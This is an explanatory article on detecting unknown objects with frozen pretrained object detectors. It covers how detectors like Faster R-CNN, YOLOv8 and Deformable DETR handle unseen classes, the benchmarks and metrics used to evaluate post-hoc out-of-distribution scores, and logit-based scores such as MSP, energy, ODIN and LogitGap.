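# Detecting unknown objects with a pretrained object detector, without retraining it

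## What a frozen detector does with an object it was not trained on

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class name and a confidence between 0 and 1. The names come from a fixed list set by the labels in the training data, with 20 classes for PASCAL-VOC and 80 for MS-COCO, two widely used collections of annotated photographs. The list has no entry for "something else", so an object from outside it gets either a familiar name or no box at all. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) gives an example in which a detector draws a box around a giraffe and labels it "horse" with a confidence of 0.96.

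Researchers call objects of the listed classes in-distribution (ID), or known, and all other objects out-of-distribution (OoD), or unknown. One way to catch the mislabelled giraffe is to retrain the detector with unknown objects in mind. The other is to keep the detector frozen, meaning its weights don't change, and add a check on its computations, called a post-hoc method. A post-hoc method may still use training data, by running the frozen detector over thousands of training images and storing statistics such as the average internal activation for each class. PLUM, the post-hoc score that Lee and colleagues propose, was 0.002 for the giraffe on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.92 for a real horse. At least in this example, the network's internal activations contained evidence against "horse" that its class output did not reflect.

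### From image to labelled boxes

The first part of a detector is the backbone, a stack of layers that turns the image into feature maps. A feature map is a grid in which every cell holds a vector of activations. The grids become coarser and the vectors longer in deeper layers. In ResNet-50, a common backbone, the last stage (res5) produces one vector of 2,048 numbers for every 32 × 32 pixels, so its stride, the number of pixels per cell along one side, is 32.

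An object 20 pixels wide is smaller than one such cell. Most detectors therefore add a feature pyramid, a group of layers that combines the coarse deep maps with finer, earlier ones and produces a map at each of several strides. The final layers use these maps to compute box coordinates and one raw number per class, called a logit, for every candidate location. Another function then converts the logits into confidences.

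This yields far more candidates than objects. YOLOv8, a popular detector, predicts at strides 8, 16 and 32, which gives 80² + 40² + 20² = 8,400 candidates for an image of 640 × 640 pixels. Two filters reduce this number. The confidence threshold drops every box whose best class scores below a set value. Non-maximum suppression then removes duplicates by keeping only the most confident of any strongly overlapping boxes of the same class. For a detector with the PASCAL-VOC classes, Lee and colleagues use a confidence threshold of 0.5728. The giraffe's box, at 0.96, is well above it. If its best class had scored only 0.4, the box would have been dropped, and later steps would have had no sign that the image contained an animal.

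Three families of detector share this outline and differ in ways that matter for a post-hoc method.

Faster R-CNN works in two stages. The first, a region proposal network, marks areas that may hold an object of any class, and the second classifies each proposal and adjusts its box (Joseph, Khan and colleagues, 2021, *Towards Open World Object Detection*). An object without a proposal never reaches the classifier. Conveniently, the second stage already collects features inside each proposal, and all levels of the feature pyramid have the same number of channels (numbers per cell).

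One-stage detectors such as YOLOv8 skip the proposals and predict a class and a box directly from each cell. Martinez-Seras, Del Ser and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Inherent Robustness of One-Stage Object Detection against Out-of-Distribution Data* that, as a result, each stride makes its predictions through its own layers, so vectors from two strides may differ in length and in what their entries mean. A post-hoc method for these detectors has to record which stride a box came from and compare it only with known objects from the same stride.

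Deformable DETR passes the backbone's features to a transformer, a network that combines information from different places through learned attention weights. A fixed number of query vectors, usually 300, each gather information from the image and return one box with its class scores. Training pairs each labelled object with exactly one query, so the network learns not to produce duplicates and does not need non-maximum suppression. Its standard form has no proposal boxes, so Lee and colleagues read features inside the output box. For Faster R-CNN they use the proposal, because that is the region the second stage classified.

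### Turning a box into a vector

Boxes vary in size, but comparing objects requires vectors of the same length. These are usually computed with RoIAlign, which lays a grid over the box, often 7 × 7, and computes a vector for each grid cell by interpolating between the nearest cells of the feature map. Interpolation avoids having to round the box's edges to whole feature-map cells. For example, a box 100 pixels wide spans 3.125 cells at stride 32, and RoIAlign divides that exact span into seven equal columns.

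Faster R-CNN's second stage uses the full grid. Lee and colleagues average it, which gives the box feature

$$\phi(x,b)=\frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j=1}^{7}\mathrm{RoIAlign}(A(x),b)_{ij}$$

where $A(x)$ is the feature map of image $x$ and $b$ is the box. With res5 the result has 2,048 entries whether the box holds a distant bird or a bus that fills the frame. Averaging throws away where in the box the object sits, which is welcome, because detectors rarely place a box exactly.

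The giraffe's pooled box feature also carries information about the grass and sky around it, because each activation in a deep map depends on a patch of the image much larger than its own cell. Small boxes also lose detail because the map is coarse. At stride 32, a box 40 pixels wide spans only 1.25 cells, so its 49 grid vectors are blends of the same few activations.

### Known, unknown and background

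An image classifier with an OoD check makes one decision per image, while a detector makes one for each of thousands of regions, most of which contain no object. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Unknown-Aware Object Detection*, stress that one image can be OoD in some regions and ID in others, as when a deer stands on a road full of cars. Their example detector labels the deer "pedestrian". Rejecting the whole image would also discard the car detections.

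A region can contain a known object, which belongs to a trained class; an unknown object, which the system should detect but has no class for; or background, such as sky or road surface, which it should ignore. Training blurs the boundary between unknown objects and background because annotators draw boxes only around listed classes. If a giraffe appears in a training photograph and the detector has no giraffe class, the training procedure penalises any confident box on the giraffe. Joseph and colleagues write that the detector "is trained to detect unknown objects as background". This makes it likely to miss such objects later. A whole-image classifier cannot miss objects in this way because it does not have to locate them.

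"Unknown" objects include both those that appeared in training images as unlabelled background and those that never appeared. *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection* (2021) criticises earlier evaluations for not separating the two. What counts as an unknown object is also partly a matter of definition. *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection* (2022) asks whether the tires of a car are objects. If they are, a detector that boxes only the car has missed an unknown for each visible tire, and if they aren't, a box on a tire is a false alarm.

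One might expect the machinery for rejecting background to reject giraffes as well. Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020), in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*, sort detectors by how they do this and find a weakness in each design still in use. Faster R-CNN and the older one-stage detector SSD have an extra output for background. It does not act as a veto, however: even on known objects the background probability tends to exceed that of the correct class, so in practice these systems ignore it and look at each class probability on its own. RetinaNet, another one-stage detector, scores each class separately against everything else, and nothing in that training keeps the scores low for objects far from all the training examples. Early versions of YOLO first estimate whether a region contains any known object, but this estimate comes out high for many unknown objects too. (YOLOv8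 has dropped that output and relies on separate class scores.)

### The early evidence

The first measurements came from robotics. In *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions*, Miller, Nicholson and colleagues (2017) ran SSD, with the MS-COCO classes, on 30,000 rendered images of indoor scenes. The scenes contained 182 kinds of object, 100 of them outside the MS-COCO classes. Standard SSD put a known label on an unknown object 18,331 times. That figure counts boxes, and one object can have several. In a photograph from the team's own campus, SSD labelled a drink shelf "refrigerator" four times. Miller and colleagues attribute these errors to the network having to choose among the classes it knows.

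The size of the count deserves some caution because SSD found only 16.5% of the known objects at the same setting. It performed poorly on these scenes in general, probably in part because of the change from photographs to rendered images.

Miller and colleagues tested a remedy that left the detector's weights unchanged. SSD is trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. They left dropout on at test time, passed each image through the detector up to 42 times, and rejected boxes whose averaged class probabilities were spread over many classes. The improvement depends heavily on the threshold. With ten passes, and tuned to match the standard detector's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), the dropout version made 8,225 such errors, compared with 18,331 for the standard detector. With 42 passes, and tuned for its own best F1 score, it made 32,034, more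 than the standard detector, because the extra passes also produced more boxes on everything.

Dhamija and colleagues then showed the problem on ordinary photographs and proposed the first test protocol devoted to it. Their examples include elephants, clocks, scissors and wrenches, none of which are PASCAL-VOC classes. Faster R-CNN predicted "cow" with 0.96 confidence and "horse" with 0.93, and RetinaNet predicted "cow" with 0.77. Their comparison found that Faster R-CNN handled unknown objects better than RetinaNet and YOLO, so Joseph and colleagues chose it as the base for their own work.

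### Three errors, and the one a score can correct

A system that is supposed to report unknown objects can go wrong in three ways:

- It gives an unknown object a known label, as with the giraffe.
- It gives an unknown object no box.
- It flags a known object as unknown.

Suppose a set of images contains 100 unknown objects and the frozen detector outputs a box on 40 of them, always with a wrong label. A post-hoc method that scores output boxes can flag at most those 40 as unknown, because the other 60 have no box to score. Some of the 60 may have had a candidate box that fell below the confidence threshold. Lowering the threshold would recover a few of them, but it would also add many boxes on background.

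Acting on an OoD threshold creates false alarms on known objects. A plain detector cannot make this error because it has no "unknown" label. In examples selected by Lee and colleagues, a score that applies the same threshold to every box wrongly flags two known objects, a small airplane and a traffic sign cut off by the edge of the picture. The threshold also fails to catch some wrong labels. Neither that score nor PLUM flags a zebra that resembles a horse.

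This limit comes from working on output boxes, and retraining does not automatically remove it. *VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) retrains the detector, but its main goal is only to ensure that when the detector outputs a box, the object in it is really in-distribution (ID). Finding the remaining unknown objects is outside that goal. The paper notes that the number of ignored objects depends largely on the confidence threshold and the non-maximum suppression setting.

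### The alternative of retraining

The retrained methods differ mainly in what they use in place of labelled unknown objects. VOS models the features of each known class as a Gaussian distribution, samples artificial outliers from its low-probability region, and trains the detector to tell them from real known objects. SIREN, described in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (Du, 2025), adds a training loss that gathers the features of each class around a direction on a sphere, so that distance from those directions can serve as the OoD score. ORE (Joseph and colleagues) takes the region proposals that look most like objects but overlap no annotation and trains on them as "unknown". UnSniffer, from *Unknown Sniffer for Object Detection* (Liang, Xue and colleagues, 2023), learns a general "is this an object" score from known objects alone and excludes background boxes from that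 training to avoid suppressing unlabelled objects. RandBox, from *Random Boxes Are Open-world Object Detectors* (2023), trains on randomly placed boxes and does not penalise those that match no known object.

Leaving the weights alone avoids retraining, so it works even on a detector whose owner cannot or will not train it again. It also guarantees that the boxes, labels and confidences stay the same, although the user still loses every known object that the score wrongly flags as unknown. How much that guarantee matters depends on which retraining method is the alternative. VOS kept its accuracy on known objects, with a mean average precision of 48.9 on PASCAL-VOC against 48.7 for the plain detector. ORE looks worse, since *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection* (2022) reports that it needs a validation set with labelled unknown objects, and that without training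 on that set it assigns large numbers of known objects to the unknown class.

A frozen detector cannot learn to look for other kinds of object. Martinez-Seras and colleagues accept a stronger bias towards familiar objects in order to use a pretrained model. Retraining can shift that bias somewhat. When trained on road scenes, VOS output 25% more boxes on OoD objects than the plain Faster R-CNN at the same thresholds. But Liang and colleagues show that VOS still misses bags, stalls and surfboards, which they attribute to training that suppresses many unknown objects along with the background. A frozen detector's features were also trained only for the known classes, so a post-hoc method can use only what those features happen to retain about an unknown object, such as a giraffe.

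## Measuring success on known and unknown objects

Suppose an image contains two giraffes. The detector labels one "horse" and gives the other no box, and a post-hoc score correctly flags the "horse". This is a full success by one measure and half a success by another. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) describes two research communities that measure success differently. One considers only the boxes the detector outputs and measures how well a score separates the right ones from the wrong ones. The other counts how many annotated unknown objects the system reports. They also use different test images, so a good result in one setting doesn't guarantee a good result in the other.

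### Sorting the output boxes: AUROC and FPR95

Let $S(b)$ be the OoD score of a box $b$, with higher values for more familiar objects. The system accepts a box as known if $S(b)$ is at least the OoD threshold $\tau$. Each value of $\tau$ then gives two rates: the share of ID boxes that the system accepts (the true positive rate) and the share of OoD boxes that it accepts (the false positive rate). A "false positive" here is an unknown object that passes as known. Plotting one rate against the other for every possible $\tau$ gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and AUROC is the area under it. The area equals a probability:

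$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P\big(S(b_{\mathrm{ID}})>S(b_{\mathrm{OoD}})\big)+\tfrac12\,P\big(S(b_{\mathrm{ID}})=S(b_{\mathrm{OoD}})\big)$$

where $b_{\mathrm{ID}}$ and $b_{\mathrm{OoD}}$ are a random ID box and a random OoD box. For example, if four ID boxes score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4 and two OoD boxes score 0.6 and 0.3, there are eight pairs. The ID box has the higher score in seven of them, so the AUROC is 87.5%. Random scores give 50%, and anything lower means that unknown objects tend to look more familiar than known ones.

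AUROC covers all thresholds, but a deployed system has to pick one. FPR95 uses the threshold $\tau_{95}$ at which the system accepts 95% of ID boxes:

$$\mathrm{FPR95}=P\big(S(b_{\mathrm{OoD}})\ge\tau_{95}\big)$$

A lower FPR95 is better. An FPR95 of 40% means that 40% of the boxes on unknown objects pass as known when the system wrongly flags one in twenty boxes on known objects as unknown.

Lee and colleagues express AUROC and FPR95 in terms of each OoD box's rank, which is the share of ID boxes with a lower score. AUROC is one minus the average rank, and FPR95 is the share of OoD boxes with a rank above 0.05. The two can disagree because AUROC depends on the exact rank of every OoD box, while FPR95 depends only on how many ranks are above 0.05. In one of their comparisons, SAFE, which trains a small network on a frozen detector's features, had a better FPR95 than PLUM (24.04 against 29.25)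 but a worse AUROC (90.71 against 94.50).

Neither measure can count the second giraffe, which has no box to score.

### Counting objects: recall, precision and open-set error

A predicted box usually counts as finding an object if its intersection over union (IoU) with the object's annotation is at least 0.5. IoU is the area that the box and the annotation share divided by the total area they cover together.

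With this rule, an annotated unknown object can end up in one of three groups. The system may flag it as unknown ($TP_u$), give it a known label ($FN_{\mathrm{mis}}$), or output no matching box ($FN_{\mathrm{ign}}$). Montoya and colleagues include all three in the denominator of recall:

$$\text{U-REC}=\frac{TP_u}{TP_u+FN_{\mathrm{mis}}+FN_{\mathrm{ign}}},\qquad \text{U-PRE}=\frac{TP_u}{TP_u+FP_u}$$

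$$\text{U-F1}=\frac{2\cdot\text{U-PRE}\cdot\text{U-REC}}{\text{U-PRE}+\text{U-REC}}$$

$FP_u$ is the number of boxes flagged as unknown that match no annotated unknown object. These include boxes on known objects, on background, and on unknown objects that the annotators missed, so incomplete annotation makes precision look worse than it is. Some papers also report U-AP, the area under the curve of unknown precision against unknown recall, which doesn't depend on a single OoD threshold.

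The absolute open-set error, A-OSE, is simply $FN_{\mathrm{mis}}$, the number of unknown objects with a known label. A test set with more unknown objects will usually produce a higher count, so Montoya and colleagues divide it by the number of annotated unknowns and call the result the normalised open-set error (nOSE). The shares then add up:

$$\text{U-REC}+\text{nOSE}+\text{share ignored}=1$$

Used alone, A-OSE favours detectors that output fewer boxes. A detector that never outputs a box has an A-OSE of zero, and raising any detector's confidence threshold tends to lower its A-OSE because the detector then ignores some unknown objects it would otherwise have mislabelled.

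Wilderness Impact (WI) measures how much unknown objects reduce the precision of the known labels:

$$\mathrm{WI}=\frac{\text{precision without unknown objects}}{\text{precision with unknown objects}}-1$$

Suppose a detector outputs 1,000 boxes on known objects and background, and 900 are correct. Adding unknown objects to the images produces another 50 boxes, all wrong because they have a known label. Precision falls from 0.90 to 900/1,050, or about 0.857, and WI is 0.05. In this simple case, WI equals the number of extra wrong boxes divided by the original number of boxes. Like A-OSE, WI doesn't penalise a detector for missing unknown objects.

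### The cost to known objects: mAP

For each known class $c$, sorting the boxes by confidence gives a curve of precision $p_c$ against recall $r$. The area under it is the average precision of that class, and mAP is the mean over all $K$ classes:

$$\mathrm{mAP}=\frac1K\sum_{c=1}^{K}\int_0^1 p_c(r)\,dr$$

Comparing mAP between papers can be misleading because some researchers calculate it before flagging objects as unknown and others calculate it after. Lee and colleagues report it before flagging, so PLUM has the same mAP as the plain detector. Martinez-Seras and colleagues calculate it after flagging, so a known object flagged as unknown no longer counts as found. On PASCAL-VOC test images, their YOLOv8 has an mAP of 0.750 by itself and 0.719 with MSP, a score computed from the class outputs.

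Scores can also be misleading to compare when they use different IoU thresholds. COCO-style AP averages over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so it gives lower numbers for the same detector than AP at 0.5 alone. Martinez-Seras and colleagues use 0.5, and their comparison lists Faster R-CNN at 0.483 and YOLOv8 at 0.750. However, Lee and colleagues measured 48.55% for Faster R-CNN with COCO-style AP, and Montoya and colleagues list 48.7% for Faster R-CNN and 54.73% for YOLOv8. The 0.483 is probably a COCO-style number too. If so, much of the apparent gap comes from mixing two measures.

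### The VOS benchmark

Most papers that report AUROC and FPR95 for detectors use the benchmark introduced with VOS, a retraining method. Its two ID datasets are PASCAL-VOC and BDD100K, which contains driving scenes. The OoD images come from two large photograph collections, MS-COCO and OpenImages, and are supposed to contain no object of any ID class.

The evaluation runs the detector on both kinds of image and keeps the boxes above a confidence threshold chosen on ID validation images. It labels each box ID or OoD according to the image it came from, regardless of what the box contains. If the detector draws a "car" box around a patch of rock in an OoD image, flagging that box as OoD counts as correct. If the detector labels an unlisted animal "horse" in an ID image from PASCAL-VOC, flagging that box counts as a false alarm.

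Lee and colleagues give the number of boxes in their run with Faster R-CNN:

| ID dataset | Confidence threshold | ID boxes | OoD boxes, MS-COCO | OoD boxes, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC | 0.5728 | 17,155 | 1,216 | 2,171 |
| BDD100K | 0.4006 | 206,339 | 2,382 | 1,312 |

AUROC and FPR95 don't depend on the ratio of ID to OoD boxes, so they are easy to compare across datasets, but they don't measure how many flags would be false alarms. With PASCAL-VOC and MS-COCO, PLUM has an FPR95 of 44.16. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID boxes, it therefore flags about 679 of the 1,216 OoD boxes, along with about 858 ID boxes, and only 44% of the flags are on OoD images. With BDD100K and MS-COCO, the FPR95 is much better, at 24.35, yet PLUM would flag about 1,802 OoD boxes and 10,317 ID boxes, so only 15% of the flags would be on OoD images. These percentages reflect the sizes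 of the test sets and will differ in deployment, but a system that rarely meets unknown objects will also have a large share of false alarms among its flags.

### The Unknown Object Detection benchmark

Counting found and missed unknown objects requires annotations for them, which standard datasets provide only in part. The team behind the retrained detector UnSniffer therefore built the Unknown Object Detection (UOD) benchmark and annotated additional objects by hand. The detector trains on PASCAL-VOC, with 11,530 images and 27,450 annotated objects. The two test sets use handpicked MS-COCO images:

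| Test set | Images | Known objects | Unknown objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-OoD | 504 | none | 1,655 |
| COCO-Mix | 897 | 2,533 | 2,658 |

The unknown objects belong to the 60 MS-COCO classes that PASCAL-VOC lacks or to one extra class for all the objects the team newly annotated. COCO-Mix is closer to ordinary use because its images mix known and unknown objects, with about three of each per image.

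Martinez-Seras and colleagues report a U-REC of 0.153 and an A-OSE of 123 for YOLOv8 with MSP on COCO-Mix. Some rough arithmetic shows what happens to the 2,658 unknown objects:

- The system flags 0.153 × 2,658, or about 407, as unknown.
- It gives 123 a known label, an nOSE of just under 5%.
- The remaining 2,128, or roughly 80%, get no matching box.

So even a perfect score, applied to the same boxes, would find only about 20% of the unknown objects.

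This calculation assumes that recall counts ignored objects as misses. Martinez-Seras and colleagues define false negatives more narrowly, as "unknowns detected as knowns". With 407 unknown objects found and 123 mislabelled as known, that definition would give a recall of 407/530, or about 0.77, instead of 0.153.

Their other results support the broader definition, in which recall includes ignored objects. At the same confidence threshold of 0.05, they tested a version of their own score, FMap, which measures how far a box feature lies from the cluster centres of its predicted class. It has a U-REC of 0.075 and an A-OSE of 368. MSP and FMap both use boxes from the same detector, so the number of unknown objects with a matching box should be almost the same for both. Under the broader definition, the totals are close, at about 530 for MSP and 567 for FMap. Under the narrow definition, MSP's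 recall of 0.153 and 123 misses would mean that it found only 22 objects, and the totals would be 145 for MSP and 398 for FMap.

The definition of false positives has a similar problem. Martinez-Seras and colleagues describe them as known objects detected as unknown. COCO-OoD has no known objects, so precision there would have to be 100%, but they report 56.5% for MSP. The evaluation evidently counts other flagged boxes as errors too. (The paper's formula for U-F1 also has a minus sign in the denominator where the reported values fit a plus.)

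Splitting the unknown objects into three groups also helps explain differences in A-OSE. On COCO-Mix, Faster R-CNN with MSP has the same U-REC as the YOLOv8 system, 0.153, but its A-OSE is 588, nearly five times as high. By the same arithmetic, it ignores about 63% of the unknown objects, compared with 80% for YOLOv8. The YOLOv8 system finds no more unknown objects, but it makes fewer labelling errors because it more often outputs no box at all. This is an improvement only if a wrong label is worse than a missed object.

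### Known objects in the OoD images

The VOS benchmark works only if its OoD images contain no known objects. He, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined why YOLO detectors with OoD filters often perform poorly on existing benchmarks, and found that the test images are part of the problem. Their paper, *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models*, reports that around 13% of the objects belong to ID classes. A follow-up article, *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (2026), puts the figure at up to 13% of the objects in the OoD test sets.

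That is enough to distort the results. Suppose 13% of the supposed OoD boxes are on ordinary known objects, and the score ranks every truly unknown object below every known one. Those 13% would score like any other ID boxes, so the AUROC could be at most 0.87 + 0.13 × 0.5, or 93.5%, and the FPR95 at least about 12%. PLUM's AUROC of 97.51 with BDD100K and OpenImages is above this limit. Either fewer of the boxes in that pairing are on known objects, or the score partly reflects which collection an image came from.

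Montoya and colleagues inspected the images by hand and found people or parts of people in 106 OoD images, dining tables in 142, and other ID classes in four. Both "person" and "dining table" are PASCAL-VOC classes. Annotators had labelled the spoons, glasses and food but not the table underneath, so a search of the labels for "dining table" missed these images. If a detector correctly finds the table, the benchmark counts the box as wrong and penalizes a score that accepts it as known.

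The benchmark also compares images from different collections, which differ in more than their objects. On the standard benchmark, with PASCAL-VOC and MS-COCO, Lee and colleagues measured an AUROC of 89.61 for VOS and 83.55 for the energy score, which uses only the logits of the detector without retraining. They also report that *Incremental Object-based Novelty Detection with Feedback Loop* (Caldarella, Ricci and Aljundi, 2025) took both ID and OoD objects from MS-COCO, and that the advantage of VOS largely disappeared. At least some of the six-point difference may therefore come from differences between the collections. This one comparison can't determine how much, because changing the collection also changes the classes and the difficulty of the task.

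### Images without a single box

Montoya and colleagues also measured how often Faster R-CNN output no box on an entire OoD image, both in its plain form and after retraining with VOS:

| ID dataset | OoD images | No box, plain | No box, VOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC | OpenImages | 27.43% | 24.08% |
| PASCAL-VOC | MS-COCO | 35.81% | 32.58% |
| BDD100K | OpenImages | 59.23% | 53.72% |
| BDD100K | MS-COCO | 45.27% | 40.43% |

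In the worst case, published AUROC values rest on about 40% of the images. Even those images may not be covered well. In one example from Montoya and colleagues, the detector misses the camels and draws a wrong "car" box elsewhere. A score that flags the "car" box gets full credit, and the missed camels don't affect the result.

Their replacement benchmark, FindMeIfYouCan, removes the overlapping images and compares predictions with the annotated boxes of unknown objects. It has 7,767 images in six sets. For detectors trained on PASCAL-VOC, they sorted the images by how closely the unknown objects resemble known classes:

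- *Near* sets contain objects such as zebras (close to "horse"), foxes ("dog") and laptops ("television"). There are 1,174 images from MS-COCO and 908 from OpenImages.
- *Far* sets contain objects outside their list of similar categories, with 938 and 1,179 images.
- *Farther* sets are for detectors trained on BDD100K, whose driving scenes have little in common with the OoD photographs. They contain 1,873 and 1,695 images.

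Similarity measured with CLIP, a separately trained image model, supports the three levels. However, the near list includes some slightly odd pairings, such as "dining table" with spoons, carrots and bowls, which appear on tables but don't look like them.

Montoya and colleagues then tested post-hoc scores on Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector with an mAP of 70.4 on PASCAL-VOC. AUROC differed little between near and far images. For example, the energy score on plain Faster R-CNN had an AUROC of 86.5 on the near MS-COCO images and 82.3 on the far ones. On OpenImages, its AUROC was 81.5 on the near images and 81.8 on the far ones.

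The object counts show a much clearer difference between the near and farther sets. Averaged over detectors, the scores correctly identified about 14% of unknown objects in the near sets. In the farther sets this fell to about 3% for scores that use the class outputs, alone or combined with features, and about 9% for scores that use only internal features. In every set, most unknown objects had no matching box. Near objects were easier to find but also more likely to receive a known label, so nOSE was highest in the near sets. In image classification, by contrast, near classes are simply harder. Montoya and colleagues suggest the difference comes from localisation, since a detector is more likely to draw a box around something that resembles a known class.

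The two kinds of measure can give very different results. LaRD, a score that Montoya and colleagues built from intermediate-layer activations, had an AUROC of 96.6 on the farther MS-COCO images with plain Faster R-CNN, the best of all the scores they tested there. Yet feature-based scores as a group found only about one in eleven unknown objects in the farther sets. LaRD was very good at recognising wrong boxes, but the detector drew no box around most of the unknown objects.

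Two features of the experiment limit what these averages can establish. The farther sets use a different detector from the near and far sets, with other classes and other training images, so the drop in recall may not come from dissimilarity alone. And Montoya and colleagues write that only three output-based scores could run on YOLOv8, because they saw no set of features that belongs to a single predicted box. The averages for output-based and feature-based scores thus cover different mixes of detectors, and the 3% and 9% aren't a clean comparison. (Martinez-Seras and colleagues get around this obstacle with RoIAlign.)

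### Which measures to report

AUROC and FPR95 are suitable for comparing several scores on the same frozen detector, because all the scores are computed on the same boxes. Neither metric requires annotations of unknown objects, which helps when many objects in the images are unlabelled. Both should be reported with the confidence threshold and the number of ID and OoD boxes, because otherwise a reader can't tell whether a higher AUROC comes from a better score or from a detector that outputs only its easiest boxes.

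For a robot or a car that must notice unfamiliar obstacles, the most important metrics are U-REC and the share of unknown objects that the detector ignores. U-PRE shows how many false alarms come with that recall. All three require thoroughly annotated images, and they should be reported separately for near and far unknown objects, since an average over both can hide that a detector finds zebras but misses everything unlike an animal.

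In other systems, wrong labels do more harm than missed objects. In an automatic wildlife count, for example, a giraffe recorded as a horse corrupts the data for horses, while a giraffe without a box is only missing from the count. For these systems, nOSE and WI are the main measures, or A-OSE if all methods use the same test set. U-REC is still necessary to identify a detector that avoids errors by outputting very little.

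In all of these uses, mAP should be reported twice with the same IoU rule, once for the detector alone and once after removing the boxes that the score flags. The difference measures how much removing those boxes reduces detection performance on known objects.

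## Scoring a box from its class outputs

The OoD scores that take the least computation use only the logits, which the detector has already computed for every box. They need a set of known objects for choosing the OoD threshold, but no second network or stored features. Researchers developed these scores for classifiers that assign one label to a whole image, and Montoya and colleagues call extending them to detectors "quite straightforward". Each output box has a vector of logits, one per known class, and the score is a function of that vector. Detection software often returns just the top class and its confidence, so the user's only extra step is to keep the whole vector.

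### The formulas

Let $z_1,\dots,z_K$ be the logits of a box for the $K$ known classes. The oldest of these scores, maximum softmax probability (MSP), converts them into probabilities that sum to 1 and takes the largest:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}},\qquad S_{\mathrm{MSP}}=\max_k p_k$$

Maximum logit skips the conversion, and the energy score combines all the logits in a smooth version of the maximum:

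$$S_{\mathrm{max}}=\max_k z_k,\qquad S_{\mathrm{energy}}=\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{z_k}$$

The energy score is never below the maximum logit and never more than $\log K$ above it, which is about 3 for the 20 PASCAL-VOC classes. The two therefore tend to rank boxes similarly. MSP can rank them very differently, because its logarithm is the difference between the other two scores:

$$\log S_{\mathrm{MSP}}=S_{\mathrm{max}}-S_{\mathrm{energy}}$$

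Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the maximum softmax probability (MSP), because MSP depends only on the differences between logits. Maximum logit and energy also depend on how high the logits are overall.

Generalized entropy (GEN) uses the softmax probabilities too, but all of them:

$$S_{\mathrm{GEN}}=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k^{\gamma}(1-p_k)^{\gamma},\qquad 0<\gamma<1$$

With a small $\gamma$, such as 0.1, even tiny probabilities contribute noticeably to the sum. For example, two boxes may both have an MSP of 0.9, but in the first, nearly all of the remaining 0.1 belongs to a single class, while in the second it is spread evenly over 19 classes. MSP gives both boxes the same score, while GEN scores the second as less familiar.

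ODIN modifies MSP in two ways. It divides the logits by a temperature $T$, often as high as 1,000, before the softmax. It also changes the image slightly to raise the resulting score:

$$S_T(x)=\max_k\frac{e^{z_k(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)/T}},\qquad \tilde x=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\log S_T(x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image and $\varepsilon$ is a small step size. The final score is $S_T(\tilde x)$, which requires a gradient computation and a second run of the network. ODIN relies on this change to the image raising the score more for known inputs than for unknown ones.

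### Why detectors usually use ODIN without the perturbation

Martinez-Seras and colleagues leave the perturbation out because it isn't clear which version of it would be right for a detector. A classifier has one top probability per image, so there is one gradient and one changed image. A detector that outputs ten boxes has ten top probabilities, and the pixel change that raises the score of a "horse" box may lower that of the "car" box next to it. Changing the image separately for each box would take ten gradients and ten more runs, and the detector might then move the box or no longer output it. Adding up the scores of all the boxes would give a single change, but each box's score would then depend on what else is in the picture.

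What remains is MSP with a temperature. When $T$ is much larger than the differences between the logits, a first-order approximation gives

$$S_T\approx\frac{1}{K-\frac1T\sum_j(z_{\max}-z_j)}$$

This version of ODIN therefore ranks boxes almost entirely by the average distance between the top logit and the others.

Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose nearly the same quantity as a score of its own, LogitGap. With the logits sorted so that $z'_1$ is the largest, it is

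$$S_{\mathrm{gap}}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=2}^{N}(z'_1-z'_j)$$

where $N$ can be $K$ or a smaller number that excludes the least likely classes. Their argument is that maximum logit discards everything except the top value, while softmax discards the overall level. In their example with CLIP, known images had a higher top logit and lower remaining logits than unknown ones, although the mean logit was similar. They choose $N$ with at most 100 known images and artificial unknowns, which they make by interpolating between the features of known images and adding noise.

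The paper also proves that LogitGap has a false positive rate no higher than MSP's if MSP uses a temperature above $2(K-1)$, where $K$ is the number of classes. For 20 classes, that threshold is 38. The proof doesn't cover ordinary MSP, which has a temperature of 1, and at very high temperatures the two scores give nearly the same ranking. The evidence for preferring LogitGap therefore comes from the paper's experiments, which show gains over MSP and maximum logit but were run on whole images rather than boxes.

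### Softmax heads and sigmoid heads

Faster R-CNN computes its confidences with a softmax over the known classes and background. The classes compete, so a higher confidence for "horse" means a lower one for something else. YOLOv8 instead passes each logit through its own sigmoid:

$$\sigma(z_k)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_k}}$$

In a detector with sigmoid outputs, each class has a separate yes-or-no output, so all of the confidences can be low, and two can be high at once. The overall level of the logits is meaningful because a logit of 0 is a confidence of 0.5. Softmax training doesn't fix this level, because adding the same number to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the training loss.

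Martinez-Seras and colleagues still calculate MSP for YOLOv8 by applying it to the raw logits before the sigmoid, although the detector was not trained to produce the resulting probability. For a sigmoid output, $e^{z_k}$ equals the odds of class $k$, which is its confidence divided by one minus its confidence. MSP is therefore the top class's share of the total odds, and energy is the logarithm of that total.

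These can point in opposite directions. Suppose a detector with three classes outputs box A with logits $(-2,-6,-6)$ and box B with logits $(1,0.5,-6)$:

| Score | Box A | Box B | Rated more familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.96 | 0.62 | A |
| ODIN, $T=1000$, no perturbation | 0.33422 | 0.33417 | A |
| GEN, $\gamma=0.1$ | −2.05 | −2.20 | A |
| LogitGap, all classes | 4.00 | 3.75 | A |
| Maximum logit | −2 | 1 | B |
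| Energy | −1.96 | 1.47 | B |
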